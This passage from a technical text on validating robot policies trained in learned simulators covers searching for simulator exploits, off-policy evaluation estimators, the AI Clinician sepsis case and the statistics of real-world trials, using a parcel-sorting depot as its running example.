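where p(xₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ under normal conditions and C is a large penalty. The adversary must first cause a failure to avoid the penalty, and then do so with the most probable disturbances it can find. The result is a likely failure, which is more useful to an engineer than one requiring a hurricane.

In its original form, this method searches for conditions in which a fixed policy fails. The depot's engineers could adapt it to exploits by maximising

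Ĝ(τ) + β Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

where Ĝ(τ) is the simulated return of rollout τ, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the optimised policy takes action aₜ after observing oₜ. Setting β to zero permits any behaviour within the action limits. A larger β favours exploits that the policy is likely to reach.

Suppose one exploit requires three unusual actions, each of which the policy takes with probability 0.1 when the opportunity arises. It will occur in about 1 in 1,000 episodes, or about twice in a shift of 2,000 parcels. Another exploit requires six actions with a probability of 0.01 each, so this policy will almost never reach it. The engineers should test the more likely exploit first, though further training could make the other one common.

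### An exploit in fast arm movements

Suppose the depot's log contains no arm movements faster than 0.5 metres per second, although the motors can reach 1.5. The simulator has learned from slow lifts that parcels stay in the gripper, and it extrapolates this to fast lifts. The engineers reward the policy for parcels sorted per minute, so training favours faster movements.

| Arm speed | Attempts per minute | Predicted chance of holding | Real chance of holding | Simulated return | Real return | Gap |
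|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 10 | 95% | 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 m/s | 15 | 96% | 60% | 14.4 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 m/s | 20 | 97% | 20% | 19.4 | 4.0 | 15.4 |

A search that maximises simulated return picks the highest speed, where the simulator predicts about twice the output of the old controller and the real arm would achieve less than half of it. A search for disagreement between two simulators might miss this if both learned from the same slow lifts. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* describes the underlying problem as an action-coverage gap, meaning that a simulator's estimates hold only where the new policy's actions overlap with those in the data.

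The action limits also determine what the search can find. If the engineers capped the search at 0.5 metres per second, it would miss this exploit, and the clean result would not apply to a controller that allows 1.5 metres per second. If they imposed the lower cap on the real controller too, the policy could no longer use the exploit.

Ten real lifts at full speed would be enough to expose the error, because on average eight of the parcels would fall. If the simulator's 97% figure were correct, the chance of eight or more falling would be less than one in a billion. Confirming a large exploit therefore takes far fewer trials than showing that damage is rare.

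### Choosing which candidates to run

A parcel leaving the gripper at 1.5 metres per second could hit someone or break a camera. The candidates that most need a real trial are often the most dangerous to run, so a team that runs only the safe ones will get a biased result.

Suppose the search produces 40 clusters, and the engineers consider 30 of them safe to run. Those 30 average a 95% success rate in the simulator and 88% on the belt, a gap of seven points. The other ten average 97% in the simulator but, unknown to the engineers, would average 20% on the belt. The average gap over all 40 is 24.5 points, so reporting seven points as the result of the search would be badly misleading.

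The engineers can still put bounds on the average gap without the missing trials. The real success rate of the ten untested clusters must lie between 0% and 100%, so the average gap over all 40 lies between 4.5 and 29.5 points. If they count every untested cluster as a failure, the overall failure rate is 34%, compared with 12% among those they ran. The true average gap falls within this range, and the range's width shows how much the untested candidates could change the result.

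Some candidates can be made safe to run without removing the suspected error. The engineers can use soft dummy parcels, pad the frame and keep people out of the area. They can also stop a run just after the disputed moment, since they only need to know whether the grip holds. Slowing the whole movement would defeat the purpose, because the error appears only at high speed.

Another option is to increase the speed in stages. If the real chance that the grip holds falls steadily between 0.5 and 1.0 metres per second, it will be about 78% at 0.75, while the simulator still predicts about 95%. The engineers could detect that difference with a few dozen lifts and stop before reaching a dangerous speed. This works only for errors that grow gradually. If the grip held up to 1.2 metres per second and then failed completely, tests at lower speeds would not reveal the problem.

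If a candidate is still too dangerous to run, the engineers can test it in a hand-built physics simulator. Failure there is a good reason to reject the candidate, but success is only weak evidence in its favour, because hand-built simulators also model contact imperfectly. Within each cluster that is safe to run, the engineers should choose candidates at random. If they pick those that look most plausible on video, they will probably underestimate the gap again.

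Many teams will not have the budget to do all this on a real robot. As a minimum, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* recommends reporting whether the trajectories with the highest simulated scores succeed when the robot executes them. This check is much weaker than a full search, as the paper acknowledges.

### Measured gaps

Researchers rarely publish this measurement. The same position paper surveys roughly forty works that train, plan or evaluate policies with learned simulators, and finds essentially none that reports an exploitability gap. The count is based on the metrics in the paper's survey tables, not a full audit of every appendix, so it may have missed a few. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment is unusual in giving both simulated and real scores for policies trained in the simulator, with a gap of up to 1,893 time steps.

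Spieler and Behnke checked directly for exploitation on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the controller has to swing a two-link pendulum upright using only a motor at the joint between the links. They trained three versions of the system from different random seeds, ran ten test episodes with each, and compared predicted returns with actual ones. They describe the differences as "quite small" and conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the simulator. They suggest that the short prediction horizon helped, and so did replanning at every step, which lets the controller correct for a wrong prediction before acting on the next one.

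This is encouraging but limited evidence. The task has a single control, whereas a robot arm has several. Dream-MPC's average score on it was 147 out of 1,000, so the simulator mostly had to predict poor performance, and a gap between predicted and actual return is more worrying when the predicted return is high. The system also kept collecting new episodes during training and refitting the simulator to them, so the simulator had been trained on much of the policy's own behaviour, whereas the depot's simulator has only an old log to learn from.

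Gaps are often much smaller than Doom's when the policies are fixed. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight frozen robot policies from the same 300 starting states in its learned simulator and in the hand-built simulator, LIBERO. The policies' success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The learned simulator's success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most, and it ranked all eight policies correctly. A fine-tuned public video model differed from LIBERO by 8.3 points on average and underrated the strongest policy by 18.3. Because the policies were frozen, these differences measure the sim-to-real gap rather than the exploitability gap.

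### How the gap changes with more optimisation

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good policies, the best scored about 16 points too high. With the same independent errors, the best of 10,000 would score 19 points too high and the best of a million 24, so the overestimate would grow slowly. Real simulators can be much worse, because the overestimate may stay small for most of the search and then jump when the optimiser reaches one badly modelled movement, such as the fast lift.

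*DRILL* (2026) reports how the real score changes as optimisation continues. It tests WMPO, an earlier method for training robot policies inside a learned simulator, on a set of long tasks in LIBERO. The success rate in LIBERO was 64.2% after 10,000 training steps, 65.1% after 14,000 and 64.4% after 20,000, and these differences are well within the margin of error. When the researchers trained the simulator with DRILL's own method, which aims to improve the policy instead of matching pixels, the success rate reached 81.3% after 10,000 steps. The quality of the simulator therefore limited the policy more than the amount of training did.

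These figures cover success in LIBERO only, and a team also needs the curve for success inside the learned simulator to interpret them. If success in the simulator kept rising while success in LIBERO stayed flat, the policy was exploiting the simulator more and more. If both were flat, the gap stayed the same and the extra training achieved nothing.

Spieler and Behnke found that more search, through extra optimisation steps or a longer planning horizon, also lowered the real score in some environments. They suggest that the simulator may be too inaccurate when the planning horizon is longer than the one used to train the simulator.

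However, the gap does not always widen with training. Spieler and Behnke tracked TD-MPC2, the system on which they built one version of their controller, on Dog Run, where a simulated dog has 38 controls. Its predictions of future return were higher than the average return over 100 episodes early in training, and lower by the end. TD-MPC2 also learns from new episodes, so real experience can correct an optimistic prediction soon after the planner acts on it, whereas a policy trained against a fixed log gets no such correction.

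In their own search, the depot's engineers can record the largest confirmed gap at a quarter, half, all and double the search budget. If the gap is still growing at the end, a larger search will probably find something worse.

### What an empty search shows

A search that finds no exploit shows only that this method, with this budget, these starting points and these action limits, did not find one. Large numbers of random trials can be especially misleading. If an exploit requires ten specific actions in a row, and a random search picks the right one 10% of the time at each step, the search would need about ten billion attempts on average. An optimiser whose simulated reward rises slightly after each correct action can find the steps one at a time, in about a hundred attempts. Millions of random rollouts without an exploit would therefore be weak evidence that training won't find one.

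The engineers can test their search by planting errors in a copy of the simulator. For example, they might alter the copy so that a parcel always lands in the bin if the gripper opens at one particular height, then run the search without any information about where the error is. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted errors, it is probably good at finding errors of that type. If it finds only three, then finding no errors in the original simulator is very weak evidence that there are none. Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so a search that finds all 20 could still miss them.

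Even an exhaustive search would cover only what the return measures. To find errors about damage, the engineers would have to include damage in the reward and check the real parcels for it.

### Repairing the simulator and searching again

Once the engineers know that the simulator gets fast lifts wrong, they can record some real ones and retrain it. Where new recordings are too expensive or dangerous, human judgement may help. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of simulated transitions and asking which is more physically realistic. If a simulated agent reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, people judging realism should reject it, but people judging task performance may prefer it to an agent that walks round in seven.

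For single transitions, RENEW models the probability that a person prefers transition A to transition B as

P(A preferred) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)],

where p is the probability that the simulator gives to each transition. If the simulator gives the realistic one 0.1 and the impossible one 0.4, it predicts only a 20% chance that the person will prefer the realistic one. Training adjusts the simulator to raise that figure. RENEW asks most of its questions about states where an ensemble of networks disagrees, and recalculates the disagreement after each round.

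Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on simulators of small mazes, using 1,600 preferences per simulator and ten random seeds. The table gives the share of transitions that each simulator predicted correctly.

| Simulator | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Repaired with evenly spread questions | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
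| Repaired with RENEW | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The repair clearly improved the predictions, but the preferences came from a program that knew the true outcomes, whereas real people would make mistakes. The method also worked less well with continuous motion, which is closer to the depot's problem. On two simple control tasks, evenly spread questions gave lower errors than RENEW's targeted ones in the setting with the most training updates. People also could not easily correct the depot's exploit with this method, because a video of a fast lift that holds looks plausible. The simulator's mistake is to predict that outcome 97% of the time instead of 20%.

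Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not the returns of policies trained in the repaired simulators. At 94.9% accuracy, a random 20-step route through the largest maze has about a 35% chance of containing no wrong prediction, if errors are spread evenly. An optimiser will search for routes where the remaining errors raise the simulated return. The proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still applies after a repair, because the repaired simulator is still imperfect.

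Repairs can also introduce new errors, because retraining changes weights that the network uses for many predictions, not only the faulty ones. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the version with evenly spread questions raised the average prediction error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, although RENEW lowered it to 0.0257. The engineers therefore need to run a new search with the full budget after every repair. Rerunning the old candidates only checks whether the known exploits are gone.

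*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) builds this cycle into training for a battle game with ten heroes. The researchers repeatedly retrained the simulator on the policy's newest real games, where the simulator's errors matter most, then trained the policy further. A penalty kept the policy close to the best version so far, and a new version replaced that one only if it won real games from fresh random seeds. The final policy won 70% of its real games on one of the two sides. Because the researchers used real results to choose between versions, they kept a separate set of games for the final report.

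The depot's engineers would need the same separation, with new real trials after each repair. In the next search, they may find that the repaired simulator predicts fast lifts correctly but lets the arm throw parcels into the bin from a metre away.

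## Estimating real performance from data collected by other policies

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's real return from data that another policy collected. The depot's log already contains thousands of real episodes, so the engineers can make this estimate without moving the arm. The outcomes in the log are real, so a policy can't improve them by exploiting a simulator. Distribution shift makes the estimate difficult, because the new policy does things that the old one did rarely or never. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluation still needs less data than training, because it needs coverage only along the path of the policy under evaluation, whereas training also needs coverage along the path of the best possible policy.

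### Reweighting logged episodes

The oldest method, importance sampling, counts each logged episode more or less heavily according to how likely the new policy was to produce it. Levine and colleagues write the probability of an episode τ under a policy π as

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ),

where d₀ is the probability of the starting state and T is the real system's dynamics. Divide this probability under the new policy by the same probability under the old one. Both policies run on the same belt, so d₀ and T cancel, leaving the weight

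w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ).

The engineers can calculate w without knowing anything about the dynamics. If Gᵢ is the return of logged episode i, the estimate is

V_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many logs would equal the true return J, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one takes, a condition called support. But the estimate from a single log can be far off. Suppose the old controller takes one action 80% of the time at each of 50 steps, and the new policy takes it 96% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 at each step, so an episode with that action throughout has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. The new policy would produce such an episode 13% of the time, but the old one produces it about once in 70,000 episodes. A log of 10,000 episodes probably contains none, and the estimate then omits 13% of what the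 new policy does. If the log does contain one, and it succeeded, that episode alone adds 91 percentage points to the estimated success rate.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much data remains after weighting, as it did for the reweighted calibration data. In the 50-step example, 10,000 logged episodes have an effective sample size of about six. With the depot's 300 steps, no log could contain enough episodes. The figure can also be too high, because if the log is missing the episodes with the largest weights, the remaining weights look more even than they should.

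Two changes reduce the variance. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward by the ratios up to that step only, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. With wₜ as the product of the ratios up to step t, it is

V_PD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ.

This helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode, but the parcel arm earns its reward only at the end. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of by n:

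V_W = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

V_W always stays within the range of logged returns, so one episode can't add 91 points to a success rate. But it is biased in small samples. If one episode has nearly all the weight, V_W nearly equals that episode's return.

### Fitting a value function instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying ratios. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

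Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the new policy's action there. The engineers start with any network Q₀. For each logged transition, they calculate the target r + γ Σ π_new(a′|s′) Qₖ(s′, a′), summed over a′. They fit Qₖ₊₁ to those targets and repeat until the predictions settle. The average of Q over the starting states and the new policy's first actions is the estimate. The method doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, but the target depends on Q for actions a′ that the log may not contain. The network has to guess those values, and each round of fitting carries the guesses back to earlier steps.

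The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. Take a fitted Q̂, and let V̂(s) be its average over the new policy's actions in state s. Then

V_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ wₜ ( rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

with every quantity inside the square brackets taken from episode i. The inner parentheses hold the amount by which the real outcome differed from Q̂'s prediction, so the real data correct the fitted values. *GrowthHacker* (2025) gives the main result for one-step problems, which is that the estimate is unbiased if either the fitted model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. However, the correction uses importance weights, so, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes, its quality still depends on the effective sample size.

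| Estimator | Inputs besides logged episodes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Action probabilities of both policies | Very high variance in long episodes |
| Per-decision | The same | The same, if the reward comes at the end |
| Weighted | The same | Bias towards the few episodes that match |
| Fitted Q evaluation | The new policy's probabilities | Guesses about unlogged actions |
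| Doubly robust | Both policies' probabilities and a fitted Q̂ | An inaccurate Q̂ where few episodes match |

### Actions and reasons missing from the log

All five estimators need support, as weighted conformal prediction does. Suppose the old controller always grasps from above and succeeds 95% of the time. The new policy grasps from above 60% of the time, with the same success rate, and uses a quick side grasp the other 40% of the time, which succeeds on only 20% of parcels. Its true success rate is therefore 65%.

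Every logged episode then has a weight of 0.6. Ordinary importance sampling gives 57%, because the sideways grasps add nothing to the estimate, and weighted importance sampling gives 95%, because it leaves them out of the average. The problem shows up in the average weight, which is 0.6 when it should be close to 1, but not in the effective sample size, which equals the number of logged episodes because the weights are all equal. Fitted Q evaluation would replace the missing data with whatever its network predicts for sideways grasps.

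A log can also contain an action but omit the reason for it. Human operators might have run the arm for part of the log and used fast lifts only when the shipping label listed contents that couldn't shift. If the logger didn't record the labels, fast lifts will look safe for every parcel. This is confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical test can show that the data include every such factor. Confounding is easier to rule out when an automatic controller chose the actions, because engineers know exactly what information it used.

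### Why the training simulator can't be the estimator

Running the optimised policy in a simulator fitted to the log is a form of off-policy evaluation, usually called the model-based or direct method. But if the policy was trained in that simulator, the estimate is just Ĵ, the number that training maximised, so using it to validate the policy would be circular.

Reusing the value function from training has the same problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on hospital records to choose drugs for stroke patients, and compared the training algorithm's value estimates with those from a separate fitted Q evaluation. Over about 450 training runs, the training algorithm's estimates were between 5 and 131 times larger. Fitted Q evaluation can also be wrong, so these ratios measure disagreement rather than error, but disagreement this large rules out relying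 on the training estimate.

An estimator fitted to separate data has the same strengths and limits as a second simulator. It doesn't share errors that came from quirks of the original simulator's training sample, but data from the same earlier controller still won't contain the missing sideways grasps.

The training simulator can still supply Q̂ in the doubly robust formula. Real held-out episodes then correct its predictions wherever the two policies overlap. If the policies take different actions from the first step, the weights are zero and the formula returns the simulator's own score uncorrected.

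### A guaranteed lower bound

A single estimate doesn't show how far the true return might fall below it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh addressed this in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which turns importance-weighted returns into a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. A simplified version shows how it works. If returns can't be negative, capping each weighted return at c can only lower the average. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

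J ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢGᵢ, c) − c√( ln(1/α) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − α. A low cap discards much of the new policy's return, while a high one makes the subtracted term large.

If the new policy in the 50-step example always succeeds, the bound is still only about 9% on average with 10,000 logged episodes, 95% confidence and the best choice of c. Thomas and colleagues use a tighter inequality that accounts for the spread of the weighted returns, and an inequality of that kind raises the bound to about 25%. The depot's claim requires at least 99.9% of episodes to be free of damage, so neither bound could support it, even for a perfect policy.

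The guarantee also requires that the engineers know the old policy's action probabilities exactly, that the episodes are independent, and that the belt has not changed. The recorded state must include everything that influenced both the old policy's choices and the outcomes. The engineers must choose the policy and the cap without using the episodes from which they compute the bound.

This lower bound remains valid when support is missing, since unlogged behaviour contributes zero return and only makes the bound more cautious. But if the engineers estimate the damage rate directly, unlogged behaviour contributes zero damage, and the policy looks safer than it is. They should instead define the return as 1 for an undamaged episode and 0 otherwise, and put a lower bound on the expected return.

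### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can measure an estimator's error only where they know the true return. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was an early attempt to compare methods under common conditions. The best-known successor is DOPE (deep off-policy evaluation), which Fu and colleagues published in 2021. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DOPE has two sets of simulated control tasks and six baseline methods, including importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation, a doubly robust estimator and a learned model of the dynamics.

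DOPE uses absolute error, rank correlation and regret@1. The first two work as they did for comparing simulated with real scores, with the estimate in place of the simulated score. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes regret@1 as the true return lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy. The optimizer's curse affects this choice too.

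Learned simulators have since done well on these tasks. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that the leading method at that time was an energy-based transition model, a type of learned simulator, which beat earlier methods by a wide margin. This is encouraging for engineers who want to use a second simulator as an estimator. But *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that DOPE's policies were trained online, by acting in the environment itself. They could not have learned to exploit the learned simulators that later scored them, so DOPE doesn't measure an exploitability gap.

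Recent work focuses on when to trust an estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests whether effective sample size can predict which estimates are risky. It also finds that evaluating each candidate policy on its own favourable log distorts the choice between policies, because the comparison then depends on the logs as well as the policies. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) lists known limitations, including badly calibrated intervals and conclusions that change with the estimator.

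An estimator's settings are also hard to choose, because the engineers don't have the true return to tune against. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) tests two selection criteria that use only logged data, and finds that they can favour different versions of the same estimator. A team that tries many settings and reports the most flattering result adds more selection bias.

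### The AI Clinician

The most closely examined real case is a policy for treating sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used hospital records to train the policy to recommend doses of both.

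Their method included a simple learned simulator. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, grouped the measurements into 750 states, and defined 25 actions from five dose levels of each treatment. They counted how often each action led from one state to another in 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. As a precaution, they excluded any transition that appeared fewer than five times. They then found the policy with the highest return in the resulting model, where survival earned 100 and death −100.

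They evaluated the policy by weighted importance sampling. If a policy recommends only one action in each situation, this method gives zero weight to any patient whose doctor even once did something else, so they softened the policy to follow its recommendation 99% of the time. They built 500 versions of the model and used the remaining fifth of the Boston data to choose the policy whose estimated performance had the highest 95% lower bound, calculated by repeatedly resampling patients. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

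Using separate test data was a real strength, because the best of 500 is likely to look better than it is (the optimizer's curse). But the result is suspiciously good. At the study's discount of 0.99 per step, and with stays of about 14 steps, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 17%, close to the 16.4% those hospitals recorded. On the same basis, 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, or about 8% if the heavily weighted patients had very short stays. Komorowski and colleagues note that a decade or more of trying to develop new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

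Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had shown months earlier how such an estimate can go wrong. They trained their own policy on similar records and examined the weights for 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

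Their results also changed with the estimator. The trained policy appeared to do better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimator, but not under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which favoured giving no treatment. Only the records of patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors matched that no-treatment policy, and those patients were less ill to begin with. The learned model's estimate for the trained policy was about 70, although with their discount a typical stay would score only about 50 even if every patient survived.

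In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found the same warning sign in the original study's chart, where a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that a policy can avoid being penalised for difficult cases by disagreeing with the doctors, because the estimate then gives those patients almost no weight. Their attempt to reproduce the work is weaker evidence because it used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and illustrated the policy's failings with one patient's chart.

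In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug estimate keeps only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias doesn't explain their policy's score, because the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This reasonably answers the charge that the policy scores well by withholding treatment, but it doesn't show that enough patients' treatment matched the policy, and the reply gives no effective sample size.

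The reply offers two other pieces of evidence. First, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This shows some support at each step, but little overlap over a whole stay. Even if doctors followed the recommendation half the time at each of 13 steps, only about 1 patient in 8,000 would be treated as recommended throughout. Second, the learned model predicted a mortality of 22.47% when simulating the doctors' policy, against an actual 22.5%. This shows that the model was accurate for the doctors' policy, but not that it was accurate for the optimised one.

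The original study also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same kind of chart for their own policy, a random policy and a no-treatment policy, and all three curves were similar. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so for almost any policy that recommends modest doses, mortality will be higher among patients whose doses were far from the recommendation.

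Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to treat patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept and called for prospective trials.

### The same problems in later hospital studies

Effective sample sizes in medicine have remained small. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024) reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274, and states that these are too small to evaluate its policy with reasonable certainty.

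Rhee's stroke study shows that confounding can remain even when fitted Q evaluation replaces importance sampling. The effective sample size under importance sampling was 0.21% of the data, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation for 44,894 Korean patients. The policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for unmeasured confounders. A clinically meaningful improvement on the same scale is 0.167.

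The problem was the reward, which depended on each patient's disability after three months, an outcome that largely reflects how ill the patient was on arrival. Rhee trained a model to predict outcomes from information that excluded treatment, and subtracted its predictions from the reward. The apparent advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% on Rhee's conservative estimate, and no trial measured the policy's true effect. Still, an improvement that mostly disappears after this adjustment is poor evidence for a policy.

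At the depot, the equivalent would be a reward for undamaged parcels when the old controller's log contains mostly sturdy boxes. The engineers could compare each outcome with what they would expect for that type of parcel.

### Tests to pass before relying on an estimate

The engineers should freeze the policy and the estimator's settings, set aside episodes that trained neither the policy nor the simulator, and then check the following:

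1. **Support.** For each recorded state, list the new policy's likely actions and the old policy's probability of taking them. Do the same for states that the new policy reaches in simulation, because it may leave the logged states after a few steps. Any common action with no real examples fails the test.
2. **Action probabilities.** Use the probabilities that the old controller recorded when it acted. If a person controlled the arm, the engineers must estimate them and check that the estimates are calibrated.
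3. **Average weight.** It should be close to 1. A much lower figure means that part of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log.
4. **Effective sample size.** Rhee proposes a minimum of 10% of the data, a threshold that comes from one registry and still needs outside validation. The absolute number matters too, since 100 effective episodes can't establish a damage rate of 1 in 1,000.
5. **Who carries the weight.** Compare the most heavily weighted episodes with the rest. If they are mostly short episodes with light boxes, the estimate applies mainly to those.
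6. **Bad policies.** Score a random policy and one that does nothing. If either beats a competent controller, the estimator is not working on this log.
7. **Agreement between methods.** Compare a weighted estimator with fitted Q evaluation, since they fail for different reasons. Agreement adds little if the support test has failed.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to existing practice, and the method is most useful for such policies. The depot's engineers could keep the old motor controller and let the new policy choose only the type of grasp, once per parcel. Each weight would then be a single ratio instead of a product of 300. If the old controller had chosen at random among several slow grasps, the log could provide a good estimate of how a policy that chooses among the same grasps would perform. For fast sideways grasps, the engineers would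 still have to collect new episodes on the real belt.

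## Testing the finished policy on the real system

To test fast sideways grasps, and anything else the old controller never did, the engineers have to run the optimised policy on the belt and count its successes and failures. This needs no simulator and no assumption about how the two policies overlap. But it takes many trials, which are good evidence only if the engineers plan them properly, and it is the first time the policy could break something.

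### What makes a rollout held out

A held-out rollout is a real run that nobody has used to fit the simulator or to train, tune or choose the policy. Before collecting these rollouts, the engineers freeze everything that affects the result: the policy, the motor controller beneath it, and the limits on speed and force. They also freeze the simulator, because they will compare its predictions with the real outcomes, and its output would no longer be a prediction if it had been fitted to those trials.

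The starting conditions have to come from the intended use. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) state the usual assumption that each trial's starting state is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. At the depot, that could mean taking every fiftieth parcel off the incoming line, whatever it looks like. An engineer who picks and places the parcels by hand will tend to put them down squarely and leave out the torn ones.

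The engineers also write down in advance what counts as damage, and ask someone who doesn't know which policy ran to inspect the parcels. They also need a rule for spoiled trials. If a supervisor stops the arm because it is heading for the frame, that trial stays in the count. A claim of 1 in 1,000 depends on a handful of events, so leaving out two or three such trials can turn a fail into a pass. Finally, they fix the number of trials or a rule for when to stop.

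### What a given number of trials can show

Suppose every trial has the same unknown failure rate q and no trial affects another. The probability of at most k failures in n trials is

B(k; n, q) = Σᵢ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, contains every success rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. If the policy sorts 18 of 20 parcels correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At a true success rate of 68.3%, the lower limit, the policy would sort 18 or more correctly only 2.5% of the time, and at 98.8%, the upper limit, it would sort 18 or fewer correctly only 2.5% of the time. The interval includes both the simulator's 97%, which means 60 badly sorted parcels in a shift of 2,000, and 70%, which means 600.

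For damage, only the upper limit matters. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, define it as the largest q for which B(k; n, q) is at least δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With no failures, B is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the limit becomes

q̄ = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is roughly 3/n.

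| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To support the depot's claim of no more than 1 damaging episode in 1,000, the policy must complete 2,995 episodes in a row without damage. One arm handles that many parcels in a shift and a half, so the test is practical here. Most research robots get far fewer trials, typically 10 to 60 per setting according to Snyder and colleagues, because a person has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly.

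A policy can meet the claim and still fail this test. A policy that damages 1 parcel in 2,000, half the tolerated rate, completes 2,995 episodes without damage only 22% of the time. One that damages 1 in 10,000 does so 74% of the time. A longer test that allows at most one damaging episode in 4,742 supports the same claim at the same confidence, and a policy with a damage rate of 1 in 10,000 passes it 92% of the time. But the engineers have to choose between the two tests before they start.

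### How repeated testing uses up the evidence

Suppose the policy crushes a box on trial 1,400, so the engineers adjust the reward for gentle gripping, retrain, and restart the test. Retraining is sensible, but repeating the test until a version passes weakens it. A policy that damages 1 parcel in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without damage. If the engineers test ten versions with that damage rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

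The engineers can't use the first 1,400 episodes to validate the new version either, because they changed the policy in response to those episodes, so they need to run fresh episodes for each version.

The simplest correction divides the accepted error among the attempts. If the engineers allow themselves five attempts and want an overall error of 5%, each attempt gets 1%, and the number of episodes it must complete without damage rises from 2,995 to 4,603. They have to set the number of attempts at the beginning, since a sixth at 1% would take the total above 5%.

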